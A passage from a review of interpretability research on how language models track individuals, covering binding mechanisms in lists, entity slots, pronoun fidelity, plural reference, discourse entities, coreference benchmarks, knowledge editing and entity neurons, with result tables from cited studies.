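The order index alone is not enough for longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) argue in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models combine it with two other ways of finding an answer. They designed pairs of stories in which each of the three would give a different answer.

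| | Story the model has to answer | Story that supplies the patch |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The patch is the vector at the last token of the second story, taken from the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. At that point the vector should hold whatever the model is about to use to find "pie". Placed in the first story, it could lead to any of three answers:

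- "Jam", if it holds a place in the list. Ann was second in the story that supplied the patch, and the second person here loves jam. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale", if it holds the name "Ann". The model then looks for Ann in the first story and finds that she loves ale. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie", if it holds a pointer to the word "pie", which the first story also contains. This is the reflexive mechanism.

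The reflexive mechanism is needed because attention only looks backwards. Suppose a text says that Tim loves tea, and the question is "Who loves tea?" The lexical mechanism would need to find a person whose vector contains "tea", but the vector at "Tim" can't contain it, because "tea" comes later. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to "Tim".

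A simpler explanation for the answer "pie" is that the patch contained the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the second story so that its answer was "cod", a word that appeared nowhere in the first. If the patch contained the finished answer, the model would still answer "cod", but a pointer would have nothing in the first story to point to. The model didn't answer "cod". It did when they made the same patch one layer later, after retrieval. The model could therefore give an answer from outside the story, and the earlier layer held a pointer.

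They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. All nine did two tasks, and two did the full set of ten, which ranged from musicians at a festival to entries in a Python program. The pattern was much the same across models and tasks. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism was dominant at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from positions near the one the patch indicated. The order index seems to become imprecise in the middle of a long list, so it picks out roughly the tenth group rather than exactly the tenth.

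The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise than the index, and the model relies on them where the index becomes imprecise. Of the two, it relies mainly on the lexical mechanism if the answer comes last in its clause, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", and on the reflexive mechanism if the answer comes first. It uses both if the answer is in the middle of a clause with three items.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put the three together in a formula that gives the i-th candidate in the list a score:

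score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

p, l and r are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on p, so candidates near p also get some credit, and its width σ depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the behavior of Gemma-2-2b, then compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities after new patches. On their similarity measure, 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical.

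| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer last in its clause |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| No positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Only an exact place in the list | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Equal chances for every candidate | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The full formula agrees with the model about 95% on average. This figure measures how closely the formula matches the way the model spreads its probability over the candidates, averaged over many patches, not how often the answers are correct. A formula that uses only the exact place in the list does slightly worse than giving every candidate the same chance. The earlier work on two or three pairs was right about what it measured, but lists that short don't have the middle positions where the information about place is blurred.

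Varying the wording made little difference. When lists randomly mixed phrases such as "is stored in", "was left in" and "ended up in", Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same three mechanisms in the same roles. Inserting irrelevant sentences between the groups did have an effect when there were enough of them. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and the first half of the list had almost no usable order index except for the first group. This may partly explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

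The positional mechanism marks a place in a list, and the reflexive mechanism marks the particular word in the text where the answer is. The lexical mechanism comes closest to following an individual, since it finds Ann in first place even though the patch came from a story where she was second. But it may only be following the word "Ann". Everyone in these stories keeps a single name, so the stories can't show whether the mechanism follows the person or the name. Mara's story would show the difference, because a search for "Mara" finds no match in "The baker hired Tom".

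### Two people in one vector

That sentence about the baker also involves two people, whereas each clause in these experiments' lists describes only one. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether the vector at a single token can hold information about more than one person. They described eight characters to Qwen3-32B in four sentences each, implying a trait such as bravery or patience without naming it. They then tried to read the traits from the vectors at the ends of the sentences.

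An ordinary linear probe looks for the same representation of "brave" wherever it occurs. If the model represents the current character's bravery differently from the previous character's, the probe will miss one of them. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe consists of several classifiers, which they call slots, trained side by side. For each character, another component learns how much to rely on each slot at a given point in the text. The training does not specify what each slot is for.

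The probe identified 30% of the traits with one slot, 47% with two and 56% with four, counting every character at every later point in the text. Guessing among the 15 possible traits would give about 7%. One slot had specialized in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the previous character. Traits of earlier characters were harder to read, except for those of the first, which remained readable long afterwards.

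The current-entity and prior-entity slots read from nearly orthogonal directions in the model's activations, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights. The prior-entity slot also isn't a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, because two traits that look similar in one need not look similar in the other. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.34.

Bogdan and Lindsey also intervened on the activations to test whether the model uses what the probe reads. They used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Here the words about Bob carry Bob's trait in the current-entity slot and Alice's in the prior-entity slot.

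| Question | Does the model use the prior-entity slot? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbors in the list have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone tall? | No |
| What is the tall character's name? | No |

The model can find who came after Alice by looking for the words whose prior-entity slot contains her, which are the words about Bob. Patching those words changed the answer. The model can detect a conflict by comparing the two slots at the words about Bob, and adding the opposite of Bob's trait to the prior-entity slot there made it more likely to report a conflict. But when the question was whether anyone is tall, the model used the words about Alice. Patching the words about Bob had virtually no effect, although a probe could have found Alice's height in them.

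Usually this does no harm, because the words about Alice are still there to go back to. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for a sentence in which they would not be enough:

> Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.

People find it trivial to work out that Bob prepares drinks. This is difficult for a model that processes text from left to right because "food" comes after both people and both verbs. The model has to tie "food" to Alice as the thing she prepares and to Bob as the thing he consumes, and the natural place to do both is the vector at "food". The models had to complete a sentence about one of the four facts with a single word, so they couldn't work through the problem in writing first.

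Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. A model could score 75% just by storing one fact per object and guessing the others. The newest frontier models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently.

Two control conditions suggest that the double binding is the cause. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were nearly perfect. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which has the same number of people and verbs but lets the model store each fact at a different name.

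Nobody has yet examined the internals of the models that passed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. These models might combine each person and verb into a single vector, so that "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes" can both be stored at "food". They might use slots to keep each person with the right verb. Or they might avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop after it.

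The slots also mark positions, but relative ones, so the same slot can hold different individuals as the text proceeds. Alice occupies the current-entity slot while the text describes her and moves to the prior-entity slot when the text turns to Bob. Her trait moves with her, and it is more than a word, since the longer descriptions never name it.

### How binding emerges in training

Something about training must produce binding vectors and order indices, since no one designs them into a language model. To find out what, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). Their binding task reduces a story to five tokens, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the correct next token is "tall". The tokens are arbitrary and the pairs are new each time, so memorizing that Bob is tall doesn't help.

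To test for binding labels, the researchers averaged the final token's vector over cases where that token repeated the first name, and separately over cases where it repeated the second. They then subtracted one average from the activations and added the other. If the network uses such labels, it should now give the other person's attribute. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it does.

| Training condition | Flip rate |
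|---|---|
| Any token can be a name or an attribute | 100% |
| Every token is always a name or always an attribute | 44% |
| Only five different tokens | 23% |

With larger vocabularies, the flip rate was at or near 100%. Varied data seems to push a network towards abstract labels by making it harder to rely on patterns tied to particular words. The type of network mattered less. A plain feed-forward network without attention, which receives the whole sequence at once, also reached 100%, although Li and Webb don't know how it implements the labels.

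A second task showed that networks can perform well before they develop the mechanism. The networks had to continue a pattern, for example by completing "pen cup" with "cup" after seeing "dog cat cat". Those trained on few different tokens soon learned to answer correctly, but their flip rate stayed low and rose only with much more training, so at first they were getting the right answers in some other way.

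These were small networks on artificial tasks. With two pairs in fixed places, a label only has to distinguish the first pair from the second. Ordinary text also resembles the less favorable condition in that "Mara" is almost always a name and "tall" almost never is. But Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they examined, so ordinary text is presumably varied enough in other ways.

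## Does a pronoun pick up the individual or only the most recent or likely word?

A model can't find the person a pronoun refers to by matching names. In a story about Mara, the "she" in "She left the hospital" carries almost no information about her, so a reader has to use the rest of the story to tell who left. A model that uses the right pronoun for Mara may have identified whom the sentence is about.

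The model may have produced "she" without keeping track of Mara. The previous sentence contains "her" twice, so repeating the gender of the latest pronoun would give the right answer. Matching the pronoun to "Mara", usually a woman's name, would also work as long as the story has no other woman in it. So would relying on Mara's job, since she was a nurse and text on the internet mostly associates nursing with women. Because all of these shortcuts lead to "she", the right answer is weak evidence that a model keeps track of Mara. A useful test needs a text in which the shortcuts give wrong answers.

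### Three answers to one question

Gautam and colleagues designed such a test in 2024 and called it pronoun fidelity. A typical item, slightly reworded, is:

> The technician was having a bad day, they thought. The customer felt lively; she had slept well. The technician said that ___ had finished the repair.

The right answer is "they", because the text uses "they" for the technician. Repeating the most recent pronoun would give "she", and guessing from who usually works as a technician would give "he". People make almost no mistakes on this task.

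*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested this question on ten models. The models had to choose between forms of "he", "she" and "they", so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Technician only | With customer | With customer, answer "he" | With customer, answer "she" | With customer, answer "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
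| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 51% | 33% | 24% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90% | 49% | 51% | 33% | 62% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55% | 43% | 63% | 62% | 3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 70% | 46% | 99% | 33% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71% | 64% | 83% | 80% | 27% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 85% | 52% | 42% | 46% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 80% | 89% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 94% | 74% | 79% | 86% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 43% | 91% | 35% | 4% |
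| Qwen2.5-72B | 93% | 82% | 78% | 85% | 84% |

Adding one sentence about a customer lowers average accuracy from 79% to 58%. The last three columns show that a good score can be misleading. OLMo-2-7B is right 99% of the time when the answer is "he", but only because it outputs "he" most of the time. When the answer is "they", it is right 5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B favors "they" instead.

Some of these habits are general preferences for one pronoun rather than stereotypes about jobs. When Trinley and colleagues prompted OLMo-2-7B for a pronoun without any context, it produced "she" for nearly every occupation, but in the full task it strongly favoured "he". Such a preference can also lead a model to the right pronoun.

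### Looking for the three mechanisms inside the model

Trinley and colleagues wanted to know which mechanisms produce these answers. They considered three:

- Group binding: the model ties "technician" to "they" when it reads the first sentence, and retrieves the pair later.
- Recency: the model repeats the last pronoun it read.
- Stereotype: the model uses the pronoun that its training associates with technicians.

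Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector, which could carry all three at once. Distributed alignment search replaces only part of one. It learns a rotation R of the residual stream and a mask m, a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the rotated dimensions to replace:

new vector = R⁻¹( m · R(source) + (1 − m) · R(base) )

The base is the vector from the text that the model has to complete, and the source is the vector from another text. Suppose the source text calls a technician "she" and mentions no customer. Group binding and recency both predict that the transplant will change the answer to "she", whereas stereotype predicts "he". Trinley and colleagues built three sets of 14,400 pairs. In each set, one mechanism predicts a different answer from the other two.

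They ran the search on six of the models and found dimensions for all three mechanisms in each. At the best layer, transplants produced the predicted answer 62% to 100% of the time for group binding, 64% to 100% for recency and 60% to 90% for stereotype. Because the search trains R and m to produce the predicted answer, these results show that some set of dimensions is enough to change the pronoun, but not that the model normally relies on it.

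A stricter check tested the dimensions learned for each mechanism on all three sets of pairs. Recency was separate from the other two mechanisms. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency dimensions worked 99% of the time on the pairs designed to isolate recency and never on those for stereotype. Group binding and stereotype overlapped, and in most models their dimensions worked and failed on the same pairs.

To estimate how much each mechanism contributes, Trinley and colleagues used a formula much like the one that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had fitted to lists. Each candidate pronoun a gets a score:

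score(a) = w₁ · [a = g] + w₂(r) · [a = r] + w₃(s) · [a = s]

Here g, r and s are the pronouns predicted by group binding, recency and stereotype, and a square bracket again counts as 1 if true and 0 if not. The researchers compared the resulting probabilities with the patched model's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Model | All three | No binding | No recency | No stereotype | Binding alone |
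|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.949 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.884 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.980 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.874 |
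| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.962 | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.871 | 0.859 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.964 | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.864 |

Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency, stereotype and binding together explain 91% to 99.5% of the models' behavior, with recency and stereotype accounting for most of this and binding adding little. But these percentages again measure the similarity between sets of probabilities, and they are high almost regardless of which mechanisms the formula includes, since binding alone reaches 0.86 or more in nine of the ten models.

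The comparison is also somewhat unfair to binding, which has one weight for all three pronouns. Recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, which lets them absorb some of a model's general tendency to produce "he" or "they". In OLMo-2-13B, leaving out binding improves the fit, which is odd because the full formula could have set that weight to zero. Differences of a few hundredths may just be noise in the fitting. Recency and stereotype do seem to matter a great deal in these models, but the evidence that binding hardly matters is weaker.

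### Two ways of copying a pronoun

Binding plays a larger role in experiments on attention heads. Feucht and colleagues had previously found that models copy text by two routes, one that repeats exact tokens and one that copies whole words as concepts. Trinley and colleagues expected recency to use the token route. They expected group binding and stereotype to use the concept route because both start from the occupation.

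The researchers patched the output of each attention head between two versions of a text that differed only in whether the technician or the customer came last. This identified heads that favored the technician's pronoun and heads that favored the customer's. They then switched off the strongest concept heads and tested the models on 50 new texts.

| Model | Concept heads switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
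|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 94% | 16% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 80% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 98% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 100% | 96% |

Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads never caused a drop of more than 7 percentage points. So in several models, a few heads carry most of the information needed to choose the technician's pronoun.

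The token route is usually spread across more heads. OLMo-2-1B's accuracy fell from 80% to 44% only after it lost 72 token heads, and OLMo-2-13B's barely changed after it lost 61. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, switching off a single token head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, and Llama-3.1-8B also improved. The two routes apparently compete, and these models used the most recent pronoun even though they had the right one available.

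It is unclear whether the concept route follows the technician. It goes through the occupation, but it could supply either the pronoun from the text or the one the model associates with technicians. In the example that Trinley and colleagues give, the technician is "he", so both would be the same. The word "technician" also appears in the first sentence and again just before the blank, so a model could match the two words without representing anyone, as with the search for "Ann" in lists. That would be harder if the text reintroduced the technician by name or as "the woman with the toolbox".

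The ten models are from 2024 and 2025, and none is a reasoning model. Trinley and colleagues note that reasoning models make different mistakes on this task and may use other mechanisms.

Interpreting a pronoun raises the same doubt as producing one. In "Chloe told Emma that she was sad", "she" could be either woman. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compared ambiguous sentences like this with sentences whose meaning favors one reading. Between the two types, the consistency of people's answers changed about four times as much as the consistency of models' answers. If a model's choice hardly changes when the meaning no longer favors it, the model was probably relying partly on something else.

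### Putting two people into "them"

Plural pronouns are harder for a model to produce by copying. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the natural next word is "them", but "them" does not appear earlier in the text, and no single word refers to the pair.

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, traced how small models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B, arrive at the plural pronoun. Their control sentences replaced the sister with a bike. Since people don't wave at bikes, the pronoun in those sentences should be "her". The models' preferences agreed with the results of experiments on human readers. When two names were joined by "and", the plural pronoun's probability was 0.33 higher than the singular's. Changing "and" to "with" lowered that difference by 0.67, and replacing the second person with an object lowered it by 0.86.

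Patching from the control sentences into the originals led the researchers to three kinds of attention head:

1. A pronoun interpretation head, in layer 13, links each pronoun to its antecedent. At "he" it attends to "John", and at "her" to "Mary". If the text continues with "them", it attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister".
2. Plurality formation heads, in layers 15 to 21, respond to phrases that make a suitable group. The strongest attends to all of "Mary and her sister", but stops at "her" in "Mary and her bike" and almost ignores the second person in "Mary with her sister".
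3. Pronoun selection heads, in layer 23, act at the last token and affect the choice of pronoun directly. They attend to both Mary and the sister when the answer is "them", and mainly to Mary when it is "her".

The model favored the plural more when the selection heads attended more to the second person relative to the first, with a correlation of about 0.78. To see what guides these heads, the researchers patched their inputs separately. Changing the query at the last token made no difference, but changing the heads' input at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them". The vector at "sister" therefore already marks her as part of a group by that stage.

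The mechanism is less certain. Dang and colleagues showed that the plurality formation heads influence what the selection heads read, but they inferred what those heads do mostly from attention patterns, and they present their interpretation as a hypothesis. They found similar heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium. They also acknowledge that the circuit may not be specific to coreference.

This is better evidence of reference than a correct "she", because the model has to combine information about two people and check that they form a plausible group. But a model could instead learn that two words for people joined by "and" lead to "them". Suppose Mara's story went on, "The baker hired Tom. They reopened in May." Here only the events of the story connect the baker to Tom, and Dang and colleagues did not test sentences of this kind.

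### When there is nothing to refer to

Some nouns don't introduce an individual that a later pronoun can refer to, such as "car" in Karttunen's example "Bill doesn't have a car". A model that works by copying could wrongly pick "car" as the referent, because the word is recent and on topic and only the negation rules it out.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, turned Karttunen's examples into a test for GPT-2 and GPT-3. With one noun at a time, the models did well on negation. They gave a sentence about the dog a higher relative probability after "John owns a dog" than after "John doesn't own a dog". That could have come from a habit of following negation with phrases like "it's not a big deal", so a second experiment put both cases in one sentence:

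> John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat.

If a sentence says that someone has a dog but not a cat, the next sentence can be about the dog but not about the cat. GPT-3 usually preferred the dog. But when Schuster and Linzen required it to choose correctly in all four arrangements of the two animals and the negation, it succeeded on a little over half the items. The smallest GPT-2 chose the same animal in all four arrangements more than half the time. When the models wrote their own continuations, both referred in more than a fifth of cases to things that the text had not introduced. For example, after a text saying that Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 went on to describe the bag.

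Newer models closed part of this gap. Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, found that models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families almost never preferred "the dog" after a text in which nobody owns a dog. Zhu and Frank also reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that the older models did better when the noun introducing something was closer to the sentence referring to it. People show a mild preference of the same kind.

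The newer models got the counting wrong. After "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", it is odd to continue with "The dog is very cute", because there are two dogs. People preferred the version in which only John owns a dog about 75% of the time, while most of the models were at chance. Changing Mark's dog to "a *different* dog" improved the models' scores. Zhu and Frank conclude that the models fail to treat a second "a dog" as a second animal.

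If so, the models are failing to track identity and are merging two individuals into one. But the same models strongly preferred "The dogs are very cute" after the sentence with two dogs, so they had in some way registered that there was more than one. Rather than merging the dogs, they may not have learned that "the dog" requires exactly one.

*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested harder constructions, including double negatives like Karttunen's. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" introduces a cow, so "it" should be more likely in the next sentence than after a single negation, but two versions of Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse. Starting the next sentence with "in fact" improved results on the double negation, but it also led every model to assign "it" a higher probability after "didn't own a cow" than after "owned a cow". The phrase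 doesn't affect whether a cow exists, and people's preferences were the same with or without it.

The models in that study did better than chance with "every", treating "Every farmer worked in the field" as a sentence that gives a following "he" nobody to refer to. So they had learned something about which sentences introduce individuals, but particular words could easily override it. Both of these later studies needed the probabilities a model assigns to each token. OpenAI's newer models didn't provide them, so the results are about small or older models.

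### What coreference benchmarks measure

Coreference resolution is the task of finding all the names, descriptions and pronouns in a text and grouping those that refer to the same thing. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on 27 datasets in 19 languages. Each system's score, out of 100, is the average of three standard measures of how well its groups match the annotators'.

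| System | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble | Seven copies of a specialized system | 77.1 |
| CorPipeXXL | One copy | 76.2 |
| LatticeNLP | Gemma-3-27B with further training | 74.3 |
| UWB | Mainly Gemma-3-27B with further training | 73.8 |
| PortNLP | Qwen-3-14B with further training | 68.7 |
| Stanza | Specialized system in wide use | 67.0 |
| Baseline | Older specialized system | 54.5 |
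| Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5 with instructions and a few examples | 46.2 |

The specialized systems also start from pretrained language models, but they score possible links between mentions. The language-model entries instead write out the text with labels added. The best specialized system's lead over the best language model fell from 13 points in 2025 to under 3 in 2026.

The organizers looked closely at individuals whose first and last mentions are far apart, sometimes by more than 10,000 words in a novel. CorPipe and LatticeNLP maintained their scores as the distances grew, and LatticeNLP did best on the longest. UWB, which used a similar model and had a similar overall score, lost about 15 points at those distances.

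LatticeNLP and PortNLP both kept part of their records outside the language model, much like the cards that Heim described, so these results don't show that a model keeps its own record of a character for 10,000 words. LatticeNLP read a few sentences at a time, put a numbered tag after each mention, and had access to the earlier tags when it labeled the next passage. PortNLP kept a separate list of up to 30 active individuals.

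Haiku's low score is also hard to interpret because datasets differ in what they count as a mention. The other language models learned those conventions in training, while Haiku had only instructions and a few examples, so it could have lost points for following a sensible definition that the annotators didn't use.

Porada (2025) argues in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that this is a general problem. Coreference has several competing definitions, and benchmarks that are meant to measure the same ability rank models differently. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do elsewhere. Porada also finds that language models beat earlier systems on standard tests but often fail after slight changes that a person would be expected to handle.

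The shared task partly addresses the first complaint, although it isn't a reply to Porada. It ranks systems by their average score over all 27 datasets, so no single definition decides the winner. But the average still mixes different conventions, and sometimes includes errors. On the Latin dataset the baseline scored 6.8, and the organizers later discovered that their conversion had dropped some of the annotators' groups. With those groups restored, the same kind of system scored about 37 in a preliminary test.

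## Do a name, an alias and a description reach the same stored knowledge?

Unlike Mara, the musician Prince appears in a model's training texts, so the model can store facts about him in its weights. Those texts call him "Prince", "Prince Roger Nelson" and "the founder of Paisley Park Records". The model could store one record of him and retrieve it from any of these expressions. Or it could store separate facts for each expression, which would mostly agree because the texts agree.

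Ordinary questions can't distinguish these possibilities. If a model answers that the founder of Paisley Park Records had a sister named Tyka, it may have used a record of Prince, or its training data may have included a sentence that said so. A better test is to add an invented sibling of Prince to the model's knowledge, then check which names and descriptions of Prince lead the model to mention that sibling.

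### Giving Prince a new sibling

Knowledge editing methods change a single fact in a trained model without training it all over again. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether the consequences of such a change follow. In their main example, the edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince. Two of the benchmark's six tests then ask for the sibling without using the original name:

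- Subject aliasing asks about the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.
- The second compositionality test asks about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records.

If the name, the alias and the description all lead to one record, Carminowe should appear under each.

Cohen and colleagues tested three methods that edit a model's weights. They counted only edits that had worked under the original name, and only test questions that the model could answer before the edit. Accuracy under an alias was at least 86.8% for every method and model. Accuracy under a description was far lower. In GPT-2, for example, it was 13.6% for MEND, 37.7% for ROME and 39.1% for MEMIT.

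The alias scores may not be good evidence for a shared record, because some aliases contain the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince". An edit that affects how the model processes that word could carry over to the longer name without any record of the man. An alias that shares no words with the name, such as "Wren" for Mara Quill, would be a harder test, but the benchmark's alias score doesn't separate the two kinds.

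Newer methods have not closed the gap. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared several on 120 RippleEdits edits about well-known subjects. These are their results for Llama-2-7B:

| Method | What it changes | Original question | Alias | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Weights in one layer | 99% | 73% | 4% |
| MEMIT | Weights in several layers | 98% | 79% | 3% |
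| IKE | The prompt, which states the new fact | 93% | 5% | 0% |
| SAKE | Activations in the last layer | 47% | 63% | 24% |
| MEGA | Activations in many layers | 82% | 64% | 25% |

*SUIT* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast on 100 edits of the same kind. Its own method and AlphaEdit, another recent method, both scored 100% when prompts used an alias and 0% when they used a description.

The alias scores need some caution. In the same experiments by Cao and colleagues, one variant of MEGA scored 100% on aliases in GPT2-XL when only 2% of its edits had worked at all, so the score can't simply be the share of edits that reach the alias. MEMIT's alias score is 79% in one paper and 13% in the other. The description scores are more consistent, and for methods that change weights they are close to zero in both papers.

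MEGA does better with descriptions, but it may do so without changing a record that the name and description share. For each edit, it uses 100 paraphrases of the edited statement and ten prompts about its logical implications to learn how to shift the model's activations. A detector then applies the shift to any prompt that is similar enough to the edit. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records could therefore get the new answer because it is similar enough to the edit, even if the model has not connected the founder with Prince.

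Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, built a much larger benchmark, with 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. It takes facts from the public database Wikidata and combines difficulties that earlier benchmarks tested one at a time. A single question may use an alias, require a second fact and reverse the direction of a relation. The scores for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Method | Edited statement | Related questions |
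|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 |
| SERAC (a separate trained model handles related questions) | 99.0 | 83.7 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 |

The unedited model does fairly well, probably because it already knows some of the real facts used as edits. ROME raised the score on the edited statements by 32 points but did not improve the score on the related questions. These scores are averages over many kinds of question, so they don't measure performance on aliases alone. However, Chen and colleagues found that most methods did worse on questions that combined an alias with other difficulties than on questions that only used an alias.

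### Separate records or a clumsy edit?

Suppose the edited model names Carminowe as the sibling of Prince but not of "the founder of Paisley Park Records". One explanation is that the model has separate records for the name and the description, and the edit changed only the record for the name. Another is that the model has one record, which the edit left unchanged. The edit may have changed only how the model processes the word "Prince".

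If an edit leaves a second record untouched, the model should keep giving the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models, and only 20% to 27% repeated the old answer. In the rest, the model gave another wrong answer or avoided answering. This suggests that many edits disturb related knowledge without updating it, although the sample covers all of the benchmark's tests, not just descriptions.

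Other evidence also suggests that these methods store an edit under the subject's name. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) reports that MEMIT can make about a thousand edits at once with little loss in performance if every edit has a different subject. When the edits share a subject, performance drops sharply with only two, and fewer than half succeed with ten. We would expect this if all edits about Prince went through the same entry point and interfered with each other there. A question that doesn't name Prince might not go through that entry point.

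Edits can also change answers they should leave alone. *SAKE* (2025) notes that edited models often change their answers about other facts with the same subject. So an edit can fail to update the answer about the founder's sibling and still damage the answer about Prince's mother.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, with the weights unchanged, avoids the risk of a clumsy edit. Cohen and colleagues did this with GPT-3, using prompts that began "Imagine that". When the subject was described rather than named, GPT-3 scored between 66% and 91%, depending on the set of facts, so it must have had some way to connect a description to the name in the prompt. This doesn't show that a description also reaches a stored record. Nor does the result hold for every model, since Llama-2-7B scored 0% when Cao and colleagues supplied the new fact in the prompt. But it makes separate records a less natural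 explanation of the failures, at least in GPT-3.

The editing tests are better evidence of how far an edit reaches than of how a model organizes its knowledge. For the latter, it helps to look at the model's activations before any editing.

### One neuron for several names

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for single neurons that give access to what a model has stored about one individual. A neuron here is a unit in a feed-forward block that detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds.

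For each of 200 well-known people and places, the researchers wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They measured every neuron's response at the end of the name, relative to its usual response, and ranked the neurons by

score = (mean response)² / standard deviation of the responses

A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the individual regardless of the question in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the individuals.

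Reversing the sign of the neuron associated with Barack Obama and tripling its strength cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Trump stayed at 99.6%. This kind of selective loss occurred for 131 of the 200 people.

For the second intervention, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many individuals, and switched on one neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was there. With the right neuron, the correct answer was among the model's five likeliest next tokens 63% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with another individual's neuron, it was 2%. (They chose the neuron's strength separately for each individual, which may flatter the result.)

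They then repeated the search under other names. Most variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the results were similar for forms of "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. This is more direct evidence than the editing tests provide that several names can share an access point.

However, it covers only three individuals, and a search shows only that the neuron responds to a variant, not that recall under that variant depends on the neuron. The causal evidence was also weaker in the six other models that Yona and colleagues studied.

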